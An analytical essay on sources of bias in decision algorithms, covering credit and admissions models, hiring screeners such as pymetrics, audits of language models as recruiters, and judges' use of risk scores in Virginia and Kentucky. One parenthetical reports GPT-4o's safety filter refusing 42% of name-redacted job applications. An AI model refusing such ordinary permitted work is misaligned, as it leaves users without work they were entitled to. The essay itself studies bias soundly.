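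One objection is that such a search could go on forever. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, treat the question as one of when to stop. Let U be the disparity of the best model found so far, c the cost of training another and b the value of reducing the disparity by one unit. The developer should stop when:

expected reduction in U from one more model ≤ c/b

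The developer does not know the left-hand side, so the researchers derived an upper limit on it that holds with high probability. They then repeatedly retrained models on public credit and housing data. After about 60 models, each new one reduced the disparity by only hundredths of a percent on average. In several cases, the gains were tiny after fewer than 10 models.

When a developer picks the model with the lowest disparity on a limited set of test cases, part of that low figure may be luck. Hays and colleagues therefore distinguish the disparity measured on the test cases from the true disparity in the population. Random retraining also explores only models that share the same training setup, including the inputs, so a different set of inputs might still make a large difference after retraining stops helping.

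Suppose 60 equally accurate models have gaps between 10 and 30 points, and the bank uses the one with a gap of 30. The records did not make that choice necessary. The model's designer either chose it over the alternatives or never looked for any, so it is reasonable to hold the designer responsible for the 20 points above the smallest gap.

### Is bias a data problem?

These findings support Google researcher Sara Hooker's argument, in *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* (2021), against the belief that a model merely reflects the bias in its data. She gives examples of design choices that can affect accuracy for groups with few records, including the length of training and the use of differential privacy, which limits how much a model can reveal about any one person's record.

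Hooker also argues that the usual repairs to data, such as resampling or reweighting the records, require too much information. A team has to know in advance which sensitive features cause the bias, and it needs complete labels for those features and their proxies. Changing the model can be easier. Suresh and Guttag make a related objection to the phrase "data is biased", which treats data as a fixed object and hides the human decisions that produced it.

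A model that adds no bias to the records can still be unjust, as Hall and colleagues acknowledge about their own measure. If an advantaged group receives the better outcome more often in the records, a model with zero amplification will continue to give it that outcome more often. Pushing amplification below zero may require the model to turn down qualified members of that group while accepting similarly qualified members of the other, which would break calibration.

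Hooker is right that the model can be a cause of bias, and the retraining experiments leave little doubt about it. They give less support to the idea that better model design can replace better records. Design can still affect how much label bias reaches the predictions. In the care management data, for example, a model did better without past spending.

### When an application reveals the applicant's sex

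*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) works out this effect for models that read text, which usually turn a document into an embedding, a long list of numbers that captures its content. The paper examines how much of a prejudice in past ratings would pass through the embedding into new predictions.

Let Y be the score an applicant deserves and B the bias that raters add, so that the label is Y + B. Suppose B averages β_m for men and β_f for women and is otherwise unrelated to the application. Let R be the representation the model receives, and π the probability that an applicant with that representation is male. The best possible prediction of the biased label is then:

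E[Y + B | R] = E[Y | R] + π β_m + (1 − π) β_f = E[Y | R] + β_f + (β_m − β_f) π

To measure bias, Isley and colleagues used a paired-resume audit, which compares near-identical applications that differ only in signals of group membership. They rewrote each application in a male and a female version and subtracted the predictions. β_f cancels, which leaves:

audit bias = baseline bias + (β_m − β_f) × average of [π(male version) − π(female version)]

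The baseline is the difference the model would show if it had trained on deserved scores. The last factor measures how fully the representation reveals the applicant's sex. It ranges from 0, where the representation reveals nothing about sex and none of the raters' prejudice appears in the audit, to 1, where it reveals sex completely and the model passes on all of the prejudice.

The researchers tested the formula on 1,112 applications to a master's program in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. They treated these scores as correct, then planted a bias by raising men's scores by b points on average and lowering women's by the same amount. With standard embeddings, the formula's last factor was 0.91, so at b = 1, where the raters favored men by 2 points, the formula predicts that 1.82 points will reach the model. The measured audit bias broadly followed the predictions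 as b increased. When the program admitted the top 20% by predicted score, the share of women fell to almost zero at b = 2.5, and the admitted class had lower original scores.

Removing names, pronouns and other obvious signals only partly hid applicants' sex. Given the embeddings of a random man's application and a random woman's, a model could tell which was which 99.6% of the time before the removal and 81.3% of the time after it. The cleaned applications pass a paired-resume audit automatically, because the male and female versions become identical. But the model can still use traces of sex elsewhere in the text to reproduce the prejudice, so passing the audit doesn't show that the model is unbiased.

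Isley and colleagues then replaced the embeddings with a rubric. They worked with admissions officers to list 396 things the officers considered relevant, such as grades in particular courses and the strength of a recommendation, and had a language model score each application on them. The rubric scores revealed much less about applicants' sex, with a ranking test result of 61.7%. Models that used the rubric showed almost no audit bias at any value of b and selected the strongest and most gender-balanced classes of all the methods tested. Models that used the embeddings, alone or with the rubric, predicted the biased scores more accurately and the original scores less accurately.

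The comparison favored the rubric because the researchers built it from the officers' scoring guide and then judged it by the officers' scores. A separate check on students who had enrolled in 2024 partly addresses this problem. It used first-year grades in quantitative courses as the outcome, with a similar bias planted in them, and the rubric models again selected better students than the embedding models. The evidence is still limited because the planted bias was unusually simple, depending only on the applicant's sex, and all the data came from one program.

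The experiment also produced a clear case of introduced bias. When Isley and colleagues trained a model on the original scores, with no planted advantage, its predictions favored the female version of an application by 0.64 points (margin of error 0.56). The officers do not seem to have caused this, because their scores for men and women did not differ significantly after adjustment for the rubric items. More likely, the embeddings missed some relevant qualities that were more common among women, so the model used sex as a substitute for them.

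### Faults that every version shares

If the auditor had retrained that model with a hundred different seeds, the 0.64-point bias would probably have appeared in nearly every run, and she might have blamed the admissions officers. Varying the seed can't reveal the effect of a design choice that all the versions share. She would have had to change the representation to see that a model trained on the officers' scores need not have this bias.

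Changing the design will not reveal a fault in the label either, such as crimes missing from arrest records, because the training and test cases both contain it. Isley and colleagues deliberately created such a fault by raising the scores of applicants who had studied economics, business or engineering, most of whom were men, and lowering everyone else's. The rubric models still showed almost no audit bias, since changing a name or pronoun does not change an applicant's major. But the rubric included the major, so the models learned to reward the favored subjects. As the added advantage grew, the classes they chose became weaker than those chosen with ordinary embeddings. The researchers could detect this because they had kept the original scores, but a school whose officers had favored economists for years would have only the biased scores.

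## Testing hiring screeners

Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool is the usual example of software that inherited an employer's prejudice. As Dastin reported in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), Amazon began in 2014 to build programs that rated job applicants from one to five stars. Its engineers made 500 models for particular jobs and locations and trained them on ten years of resumes sent to the company, mostly by men. The models marked down graduates of two women's colleges and resumes with the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". They favored verbs more common on male engineers' resumes, such as "executed" and "captured". The engineers made the models neutral to the terms they had found but could not be sure they had found them all. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017.

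The story comes from five people who spoke anonymously. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, though it did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. Dastin doesn't say how large the penalty was or name the label the models predicted. Without the label, we can't tell how the penalty arose.

A mostly male pool of resumes is not enough to explain the penalty on the word "women's". Suppose 1,000 men and 100 women applied and Amazon hired 10% of each. The word would then carry no information about who got hired, and a well-fitted model would give it no weight. If recruiters had hired women at a lower rate, the penalty would be inherited. If the engineers had trained the models to score resemblance to past applicants, anything rare among those applicants would count against a candidate, which is closer to label bias. Poor fitting could also have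 caused the penalty. Each model tracked about 50,000 terms, and models with many weak clues and few cases tend to give some of them too much weight. Dastin's sources said that the tool often recommended unqualified people and that its results were almost random, so the models may not have matched the recruiters' decisions very closely.

### A vendor that scores applicants with games

There is much better evidence for pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants for employers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 4,197,168 applications that about 3.4 million people made through pymetrics between December 2018 and December 2022, for 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

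pymetrics does not read resumes. Applicants play 12 or 16 short online games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. For each job, the employer picks at least 50 current employees, who play the same games. pymetrics then trains a model to tell those employees' play from that of random profiles in its database.

The target is whether an applicant would do the job well, but the label is whether a profile belongs to one of the chosen employees, so the score measures how closely an applicant's play resembles theirs. The model recommends anyone who scores above 0.5, and on average it recommended 58.2% of applicants. Bommasani and colleagues did not see the employers' final decisions. They treat the applicants the model didn't recommend as rejected, because a position drew 2,404 applications on average and no recruiter could read them all.

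### Pooled results and job-by-job results

Across all positions combined, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio is therefore 0.90, and US guidance treats only ratios below 0.8 as a warning sign. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier published a similar result.

However, US guidance applies the test to each job. Bommasani and colleagues repeated it for every position with at least 30 applicants of known race. They counted adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of positions tested.

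| Group | Positions tested | With adverse impact | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 82 | 10.6% |
| Asian | 883 | 47 | 5.3% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 6 | 0.8% |
| White | 877 | 4 | 0.5% |

The often-quoted 10.62% is the share of affected positions among the 772 tested for Black applicants, not all 1,746. The affected positions were popular and received 25.87% of Black applicants' applications. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants for the affected positions at the same rate as the most favored group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have passed the screening.

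An invented example shows how pooling can hide a gap like this.

| | White applicants | Black applicants | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 70 of 100 recommended (70%) | 140 of 200 recommended (70%) | 1.00 |
| Finance job | 180 of 300 recommended (60%) | 90 of 200 recommended (45%) | 0.75 |
| Both jobs pooled | 250 of 400 (62.5%) | 230 of 400 (57.5%) | 0.92 |

The finance model fails the test, but the pooled figures pass it, partly because Black applicants apply more often to the job whose model recommends more people. Pooling can also cancel out opposite gaps. If a vendor recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses, its overall rates for the two sexes might be equal.

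In the real data, even grouping positions by occupation hid nearly all of the adverse impact. Only architecture and engineering jobs fell below 0.8 as a group. This matters for regulation because New York City requires bias audits of hiring software, and Bommasani and colleagues read the city's official example as merging data from all of a vendor's clients.

About 60% of applicants did not give their race. The researchers expect their figures to understate the harm because they had to leave out affected applicants who did not answer and positions with too few answers. The measured ratios could also be too high or too low if applicants who answered differ from those who didn't.

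The study also cannot show that the tools increased racial bias, because it compares the groups' selection rates with each other and has no figures on how these employers screened people before they started using pymetrics. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, nevertheless describes the tools as ones that "increase racial bias".

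### Where the racial gap could come from

pymetrics tries to remove group differences before it deploys a model, which makes the result more surprising. In 2021, Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, described an inspection of the company's code, which pymetrics had funded through a grant to their university. The company tests each new model on a "bias group", typically more than 10,000 past players who gave their race and sex, with each group equally represented. It searches for a set of game features that predicts well with little group difference. If the lowest group's pass rate is less than 0.8 of the highest group's, the company does not deploy the model.

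Wilson and colleagues found that the code did what pymetrics claimed. They also tried to get a biased model past the code by manipulating the data on the chosen employees. Each time, the code either flagged the model or found a version without the bias. They did not examine the checks that pymetrics runs on models already in use, or whether the games measure anything relevant to job performance.

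These findings can be consistent with adverse impact at 82 positions because the bias group differs from the people who apply for a particular job. Suppose a model recommends 50% of White players and 42% of Black players in the bias group, a ratio of 0.84, which passes. If the job's applicants play differently, the same model might recommend 60% of White applicants and 45% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.75, which fails. pymetrics may also have customized its process for some clients, and the inspection covered only the standard version.

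The choice of employees is another possible source of bias. It is the main way an employer influences its model, and it could bring the institution's history into the model. If a firm has mostly hired and promoted one kind of person, its 50 best-rated employees may share habits of play that have little to do with the job. The model would reward those habits even without any information about race.

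Chance could also affect the model. The code that Wilson and colleagues inspected used 64 game features, and 50 employees is a small sample for learning which features matter. Training on another 50 equally good employees might produce a noticeably different model.

The games may also measure some groups less well, or pick up differences that are irrelevant to the work. All positions shared 12 core games, yet about nine in ten of the positions tested showed no adverse impact against Black applicants, which is evidence against a fault that affects every model equally. The games could still be flawed, because a group difference in one game would matter only for jobs whose chosen employees stood out on that game. As with past spending in the healthcare data, the harm could require both a flawed input and a model that relies on it.

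Bommasani and colleagues had the scores and the applicants' game results, but no view of how pymetrics developed each model, and they say that they cannot tell whether a less discriminatory alternative was available. To separate the sources, pymetrics would have to retrain the models while changing one component at a time:

| Suspected source | What to change | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
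| Chosen employees | Use other employees who do the job well, in many random draws | Games, debiasing, applicants |
| Games | Leave out one game at a time | Employees, debiasing, applicants |
| Debiasing | Train without the fairness search, then with a search that uses the job's own applicants | Employees, games, applicants |

pymetrics could do this without asking anyone to apply again, because it stored applicants' game results and its models always give the same score to the same input. If the gap changed little across random draws but shrank when the firm used a different rule for picking employees, the firm's choice would be the likely cause. If the gap grew without the fairness search, the debiasing would have been helping, just not enough.

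Retraining would still not show whether a remaining gap reflected a real difference in how well people would do the job. The labels are selective here too, because employers have no performance records for the people the models rejected.

### Rejection from every position

The study's other main finding concerns individuals. If positions make independent decisions and position j recommends a share s_j of its applicants, the chance that a person who applies to k positions gets no recommendation is:

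P(no recommendation) = (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) … (1 − s_k)

If four positions each recommended 58% of applicants and decided independently, about 3% of people who applied to all four would get no recommendation. That figure is only a rough guide, since the researchers used each position's own rate. In the pymetrics data, 10% of people who applied to four positions got no recommendation, as did 4% of people who applied to ten. Rejection from every position was more common than independent decisions would predict for every number of applications the researchers examined.

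Sharing a vendor could produce this pattern in several ways. The researchers found 42 models used by more than one company, and an applicant to two companies with the same model gets the same score twice. But very few people applied to such pairs, so this explains little of the excess. pymetrics also reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one bad session can count against her in every application she makes in that period. Models for different jobs may also give similar weights to the same features.

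A more innocent possibility is that some applicants were weaker candidates for all the jobs they applied to. Competent recruiters who had never spoken to each other would then also tend to reject the same people. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent measure of applicants' quality.

As a check, Bommasani and colleagues used data from *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), for which the economists Kline, Rose and Walters sent fictitious applications to 108 large companies. When Bommasani and colleagues treated applications with the same name and other key traits as coming from one imaginary applicant, rejection from every company was about as common as it would be if the companies decided independently. They suggest that the excess may therefore be distinctive to centralized screening.

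This comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and colleagues designed their resumes to be about equally appealing, so the imaginary applicants varied less in quality than real ones do. We should therefore expect nearly independent outcomes whoever does the screening. Real applicants assessed by separate employers might show much of the excess found at pymetrics.

A simulation gives better evidence on whether some applicants are unsuitable for every job. pymetrics ran a random sample of applicants through its models, which produced results for 939 people and 495 models. Each person got a recommendation from at least 52 models, so nobody was unsuitable for everything. The researchers then simulated people applying to more jobs than they really had, but only jobs that shared applicants with the ones they had chosen. These people needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected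 everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

To isolate the vendor's part, a second vendor would have to build its own models from the same chosen employees and score the same applicants. If people whom pymetrics rejected everywhere often passed at least one employer's screen when employers used a mix of the two vendors' models, the shared vendor would be a cause of those rejections. A cheaper experiment would let applicants replay the games for each application, which would show how much harm comes from reusing one session.

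### Sending the same resume under two names

The pymetrics study measured total differences between real applicants, who differ in many ways. A paired-resume audit, like the one on the admissions files, is less realistic but isolates one cause, usually the applicant's name.

Kline and colleagues ran the largest such experiment on US employers, with 83,643 applications for entry-level jobs. They sent up to four pairs of applications for each job, with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively White name in each pair. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of applicants with White names and 23.0% of those with Black names, a gap of 2.1 percentage points.

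The average hides large differences between employers. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Men and women did equally well on average, but only because some companies favored men and others favored women. Pooled audits of a vendor have the same problem, because discrimination in opposite directions can average out to zero.

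An audit like this can't show whether a recruiter or a piece of software rejected an application. But Kline and colleagues found that the gaps varied little with which outside company ran the hiring website, so they think screening algorithms are unlikely to explain the differences between firms.

### Fourteen language models as recruiters

Researchers can run the same experiment on a language model by asking it to act as the recruiter. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested fourteen models on 6,006 real job postings. For each posting, they built four pairs of candidates. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. The researchers told each model to act as a hiring manager and say only "yes" or "no" when asked whether a candidate should get a phone screen.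 They used the same wording for every model and set each one to always choose its most likely answer.

Only pairs with two different answers affect the gap in yes rates. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, output "yes" for only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and for only the Black-named candidate in 443. Its two answers matched in the other 22,628. The gap is (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favor of White names.

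| Who decided | Date | Gap in favor of White names (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Employers in the study by Kline and colleagues | 2019–2021 | +2.1 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | −0.16 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (not significant) |

Gao and colleagues write that GPT-3.5-turbo's gap is larger than the human one, based on a figure of 1.6 points from the employer study. The model's gap is practically the same as that study's headline figure of 2.1 points.

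None of the thirteen newer models significantly favored White names. Seven favored Black names by a margin that remained significant after a strict correction for testing many models, two did so more weakly, and four showed no clear gap. The results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favored men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve newer models tested favored women. Claude 3 Haiku favored women most, by 5.80 points.

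The direction of the bias clearly differs between GPT-3.5-turbo and the later models. The evidence for a difference between generations of models is weaker, because the audit includes only one model from before 2024. Size or developer may matter as much as age. The two Llama models came out four months apart, but the smaller had a gap of 3 points and the larger had almost none.

### Why the gap is not the employer's history

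Gao and colleagues gave the models in this audit only the company's name, the job title, the location, the date and a candidate profile, with no record of any employer's past hiring decisions. Whatever produced the gap was already in the model before it received the posting, so any two firms using the same model and instructions would both get the gap, regardless of their hiring records.

The bias therefore came with the model the employer bought. The employer's own records can add to it only if the employer trains the model further on past decisions or includes examples of them in the instructions. An auditor could check this by giving the same pairs of resumes to the purchased model and to the employer's modified version, then measuring the gap in how each version treats the paired resumes. The difference between the two gaps would be the employer's contribution.

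The developer still doesn't know which stage of training the bias came from, because an audit of the finished model measures the combined effect of all the stages. Pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from ordinary text, could pass on prejudices in society's writing. The developer's later training could reduce or reverse those prejudices, or add new ones.

Gao and colleagues suggest that later training turned a preference for White names into a preference for Black ones and that more recent methods have moved models towards neutrality. They point out that the race and sex gaps tend to go together across models, as one would expect if developers had trained against both prejudices at once. But between 2023 and 2026 developers also changed the pretraining text, the size of the models and much else, any of which might have contributed.

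Separating the two stages requires auditing the same model before and after the later training. Wang, Shen and Thaler did this for ten models in the hiring study described earlier. They found large changes, which supports the idea that developers' training matters a great deal. The results fit less well with the idea that this training reversed a preference for White candidates, because those models already gave Black candidates a small advantage before it.

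A paired-resume audit also misses any disparity that comes from groups having different qualifications, because it makes the qualifications equal. *PopResume* (2026) instead uses resumes based on US population statistics, which let an auditor separate the effect of education and experience from that of names and addresses.

### Cues that survive anonymization

Hiding the name is an obvious fix. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* with 60 resumes in the standard Japanese format. They paired each resume with 12 male and 12 female first names and asked five models to score the candidates from 1 to 10. Candidates with female names scored 0.16 points higher on average. Telling the models in Japanese to ignore the candidate's name and gender made no meaningful difference, but removing the name eliminated almost the whole gap.

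That last result was close to guaranteed, as it was for the cleaned admissions files, because the male and female versions became the same document. (Redaction also had an odd side effect, since GPT-4o's safety filter refused to process 42% of the applications with hidden names.)

Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested whether hiring screeners still show bias when resumes have no names. They wrote 100 resumes for real jobs in Singapore, then made 40 versions of each by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with men or women from four ethnic groups. A Malay candidate might speak Malay and volunteer at a mosque, and a male candidate might build custom computers. None of the job descriptions required a particular language.

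Models could identify the intended groups almost perfectly from these details. One model's score for guessing ethnicity, where 1 is perfect, was 0.97 with the language line and 0.13 without it. Hobbies and activities revealed the candidate's sex. In both hiring tasks, the 18 models tended to rank candidates with Chinese or Caucasian details highest and those with Malay or Indian details lowest. Chinese men most often came first.

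The gaps were modest. When the models compared each version with the original resume, the win rates of the most and least successful groups differed by about 6.5 percentage points on average. This measure exaggerates bias somewhat, because the best of eight groups will beat the worst by some margin through luck alone. But Tan and colleagues found that the order of the groups was much more consistent across 18 models than luck would explain.

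A robotics club could suggest useful skills as well as a male applicant, so the researchers also ran a test that changed only the stated language. The Chinese version still won most often in all four models they tried. The resumes used deliberately strong stereotypes, so the results show that models can react to such details, but not how often they do so with ordinary resumes.

Anonymization therefore works best where the name is the main clue. An employer could go further and give the model only scores on job-related criteria, as in the rubric experiment with admissions files, although any bias in the criteria would still affect the scores.

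### Why audits disagree

The studies so far have conflicting results. Newer models favored Black and female names for a phone screen in the American audit and favored women in the Japanese one, but models in the Singapore study favored men from two ethnic groups. Some of the disagreement comes from differences in what the models had to produce.

In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 resumes, each in male and female versions for six racial or ethnic groups. They ran every model in two roles, as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert with fairness training. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimated salary was higher for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

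Besides the names, their male versions had wording such as "technical lead" where the female ones had phrases like "people manager". The researchers therefore swapped the wording separately from the name, title and pronouns, using 300 resumes and four models. Male-associated wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role. A male name, title and pronouns raised it in only four, where they accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the gap. An audit that changed everything together and attributed the whole gap to the applicant's sex would have missed the large part that came from the wording.

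A model can be consistent in one part of a text and biased in another. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) examined resume summaries written by language models and found that the factual parts stayed stable when the candidate's name changed, while bias was concentrated in the evaluative parts.

How a test signals group membership also affects the result. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared first names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit labels such as "Black male". Cues meant to signal the same group changed the models' answers in ways that overlapped only partly, and the size and direction of the apparent bias depended on the cue.

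Other careful audits find almost no bias. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) tested models on hiring, lending and medical triage with applications that differed only by name. According to the review in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), none of the 36 comparisons planned in advance was significant after correction. Switching between rating and ranking candidates made about as much difference as changing the candidates' group. The test could detect a gap of about half a percentage point in yes-or-no hiring decisions, so it should have detected one as large as GPT-3.5-turbo's.

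*AgentFairBench* (2026), which tests models that take actions instead of only giving opinions, found significant differences in 4 of 34 comparisons. It detected a disparity that the researchers had planted, so the method can find bias. They acknowledge that a larger sample might reveal more differences.

Keita and colleagues also cite a finding of bias in the opposite direction. When Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models more realistic hiring context, the models favored Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points in interview rates, and simple instructions against bias stopped working.

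These disagreements complicate any attempt to trace a bias to its source. If an auditor tests an old model with yes-or-no questions and a new one with rankings, she can't attribute a difference in their results to training. Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by asking every model the same question, so a change in the test cannot explain the reversal they found. It would take another audit to learn whether the reversal also appears in rankings or salary estimates.

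## Testing what people and procedures add after the score

A score rarely determines an outcome by itself. A judge may overrule it, or a manager may set the threshold to fit the number of places available. These steps are part of the workflow, meaning the rules, capacity limits and human decisions that turn a score into an outcome. A workflow can widen or narrow the disparity in a model's scores, and an auditor can test it without retraining the model. She needs each person's score, the action the institution attached to that score, and a record of what happened.

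### Equal scores and full adherence

The equal-score test compares outcomes for people in different groups who had the same score. The full-adherence test replaces every actual decision with the one the score recommended, then measures the disparity again. Writing D for the gap between groups:

D(actual) = D(full adherence) + [D(actual) − D(full adherence)]

The bracket is what people and procedures added after the score. It is negative if they narrowed the gap.

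The two tests can seem to give conflicting results. Suppose a court's policy is to jail high-risk defendants and release low-risk ones, but judges often depart from it. In this invented example, each group has 100 defendants.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk defendants | 30 | 50 | |
| … whom judges jail | 18 (60%) | 25 (50%) | 10 points |
| High-risk defendants | 70 | 50 | |
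| … whom judges jail | 63 (90%) | 40 (80%) | 10 points |
| All defendants jailed | 81% | 65% | 16 points |
| Jailed under full adherence | 70% | 50% | 20 points |

Judges are harsher to group A at both risk levels, so the equal-score test finds a disparity. Following the score exactly would remove that disparity and jail fewer people from both groups, but it would widen the overall gap from 16 points to 20. This is because the score puts more of group A in the high-risk category, and judges weaken that effect by following the score only some of the time.

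### Virginia's sentencing score

In July 2002, Virginia began giving judges a risk score for people convicted of drug, larceny and fraud felonies. The state wanted to keep 25% of nonviolent offenders out of jail or prison to make room for violent ones. Its sentencing commission built a points sheet that predicted new felony convictions and set the threshold so that a quarter of defendants fell below it. For those defendants, a ticked box on the judge's cover sheet recommended an alternative punishment, such as probation, but judges were free to ignore the recommendation.

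Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges followed the recommendation in only 44% of the cases that had one. The recommendations still influenced judges, since defendants who scored just above the threshold were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison than very similar defendants just below it.

In the *Online Appendix* to a later version of their paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2023) ran an equal-score test on sentences from the score's first two years. The percentages below are converted from their regression results, which also adjust for sex, marriage and employment.

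| Held constant | Black defendants' sentences | Sentences of defendants under 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score | 27% longer | 25% shorter |
| … and the sentence in the state guidelines | 15% longer | 24% shorter |
| … and the judge | 12% longer | 23% shorter |
| … and a second risk score | 13% longer | 23% shorter |

The first row overstates what judges added because the guidelines take into account the offense and the criminal record, which judges may properly consider. The third row suggests that a small part of the racial gap arose because Black defendants more often came before harsher judges.

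For the last row, Stevenson and Doleac built their own risk score, which used more information, including race. If judges had been reacting to real risk that the official score missed, adding this second score should have shrunk the gap, but it didn't. This check is fairly weak. The official score ranked a randomly chosen reoffender above a randomly chosen non-reoffender 58% of the time, and the new one did so 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Judges may have known something relevant that neither score captured.

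Attributing the remainder to judges alone is also a simplification. Most felony convictions in Virginia come from guilty pleas, and prosecutors could see the score while negotiating them. About 30% of defendants who appeared eligible never received a score, so a test that compares defendants with equal scores leaves them out. Some of them were probably ineligible for reasons missing from the data, but the sentencing commission told the researchers that staff were less likely to fill in the scoring sheet when a plea deal had already fixed the sentence.

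The leniency towards young defendants looks deliberate. The score was meant to predict reoffending, and being under 30 added 13 points to it, while five or more earlier spells in adult jail or prison added only 9. Judges have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence because they consider young people less to blame, and Stevenson and Doleac think this explains the leniency better than mistakes about risk do.

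### What full adherence would have done

To run the second test, Stevenson and Doleac first measured how sentencing changed after 2002 for eligible defendants compared with ineligible ones. They then repeated the calculation with simulated sentences. Virginia's policy didn't specify an exact sentence for each score, so they tried several rules for assigning one. The table shows the percentage-point change in the chance of going to jail or prison.

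| Rule | All eligible defendants | Black relative to other defendants | Under 23 relative to older |
|---|---|---|---|
| What judges actually did | No clear change | No clear change | +4 |
| 1. No jail for anyone low-risk; real sentences for the rest | −19 | +3 | +12 |
| 2. As rule 1, but 12 months in jail for low-risk defendants facing prison | −7 | 0 | +8 |
| 3. As rule 2, but high-risk defendants get the average sentence for their score and guidelines | +5 | −2 | +11 |
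| 4. No jail for anyone low-risk; average sentences for the rest | −7 | +1 | +16 |

(An average sentence is almost never exactly zero, so rules 3 and 4 count nearly every high-risk defendant as jailed. That probably explains the +5.)

The result for age is solid. Under every rule, the relative increase for young defendants would have been at least about twice what it was, so judges' discretion protected them from much of the score's effect.

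The result for race depends on the rule. None of the four estimates in that column is clearly different from zero, but rule 1 would also have made Black defendants' sentences about 18% longer relative to others', a statistically significant estimate. White defendants were 11 points more likely than Black defendants with the same guidelines sentence to be classified as low-risk. The more differently a rule treats low-risk and high-risk people, the more this gap in classification affects sentences. An auditor who reports what "the algorithm" would have done therefore has to state the rule she assumed.

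Judges' partial compliance may also have hidden the score's racial effect. In the half of courts where the score seemed to influence judges most, Black defendants' sentences became about 17% longer relative to white defendants' after 2002, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more often lenient with white defendants who had high scores. Stevenson and Doleac call this analysis exploratory, and their measure of how much each judge responded to the score was noisy.

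The score did not achieve its other aims either. Incarceration didn't fall overall, and there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also seemed to use the score less over time, and one had dismissed it in an earlier survey.

A sentencing study by Ho found a similar racial pattern in how judges use leniency. According to Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*, judges were about equally harsh to Black and White defendants based on risk scores alone. But when the software recommended probation for low-risk offenders, judges more often refused it to Black defendants, whose jail terms averaged a month longer than those of similar White defendants.

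### Kentucky's new recommendations

In June 2011, Kentucky changed its rules for using risk levels in bail decisions but not how it calculated them. Judges could already see whether a defendant was at low, moderate or high risk of missing court or being arrested again. The reform added a recommendation not to demand money for release from low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, and it required judges to consider the risk level, which some had been ignoring.

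Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separated the effect of the recommendation from that of the score. After the reform, decisions not to require money rose by about 50% for low-risk and moderate-risk cases. Some of this rise could have come from judges who had only just started looking at risk levels, so she examined the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the level changed but the recommendation didn't. She estimated that judges had already used the levels in about 80% of cases before the reform. After accounting for the remaining cases, she found that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in cases near the boundary with high risk.

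Albright also looked at people charged with misdemeanors who had no risk factors. Judges hardly needed a score to see that these defendants were low-risk, yet lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points. She argues that a recommendation makes judges more willing to be lenient because, if a released defendant commits a crime, some of the blame falls on whoever wrote the recommendation.

The same thing may have happened in Virginia, which used a separate score for sex offenders. That score could only trigger a recommendation for a longer sentence, but after the state introduced it, sentences for rape became about 24% shorter. Several judges told Stevenson and Doleac that a low score made them more comfortable with leniency.

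Recommendations can affect groups differently even when the same rule applies to everyone. *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*, a Kentucky Law Journal article that draws on an earlier paper by Albright, reports that judges released moderate-risk Black defendants less often than white defendants at the same risk level. This equal-score test, like the one in Virginia, can't rule out differences between cases that the risk level doesn't capture.

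Geography was a larger factor. Megan Stevenson had studied the reform earlier in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). In their Virginia paper, Stevenson and Doleac write that her study and Albright's early results showed that racial disparities increased after the reform, largely because some regions adopted the new approach more than others.

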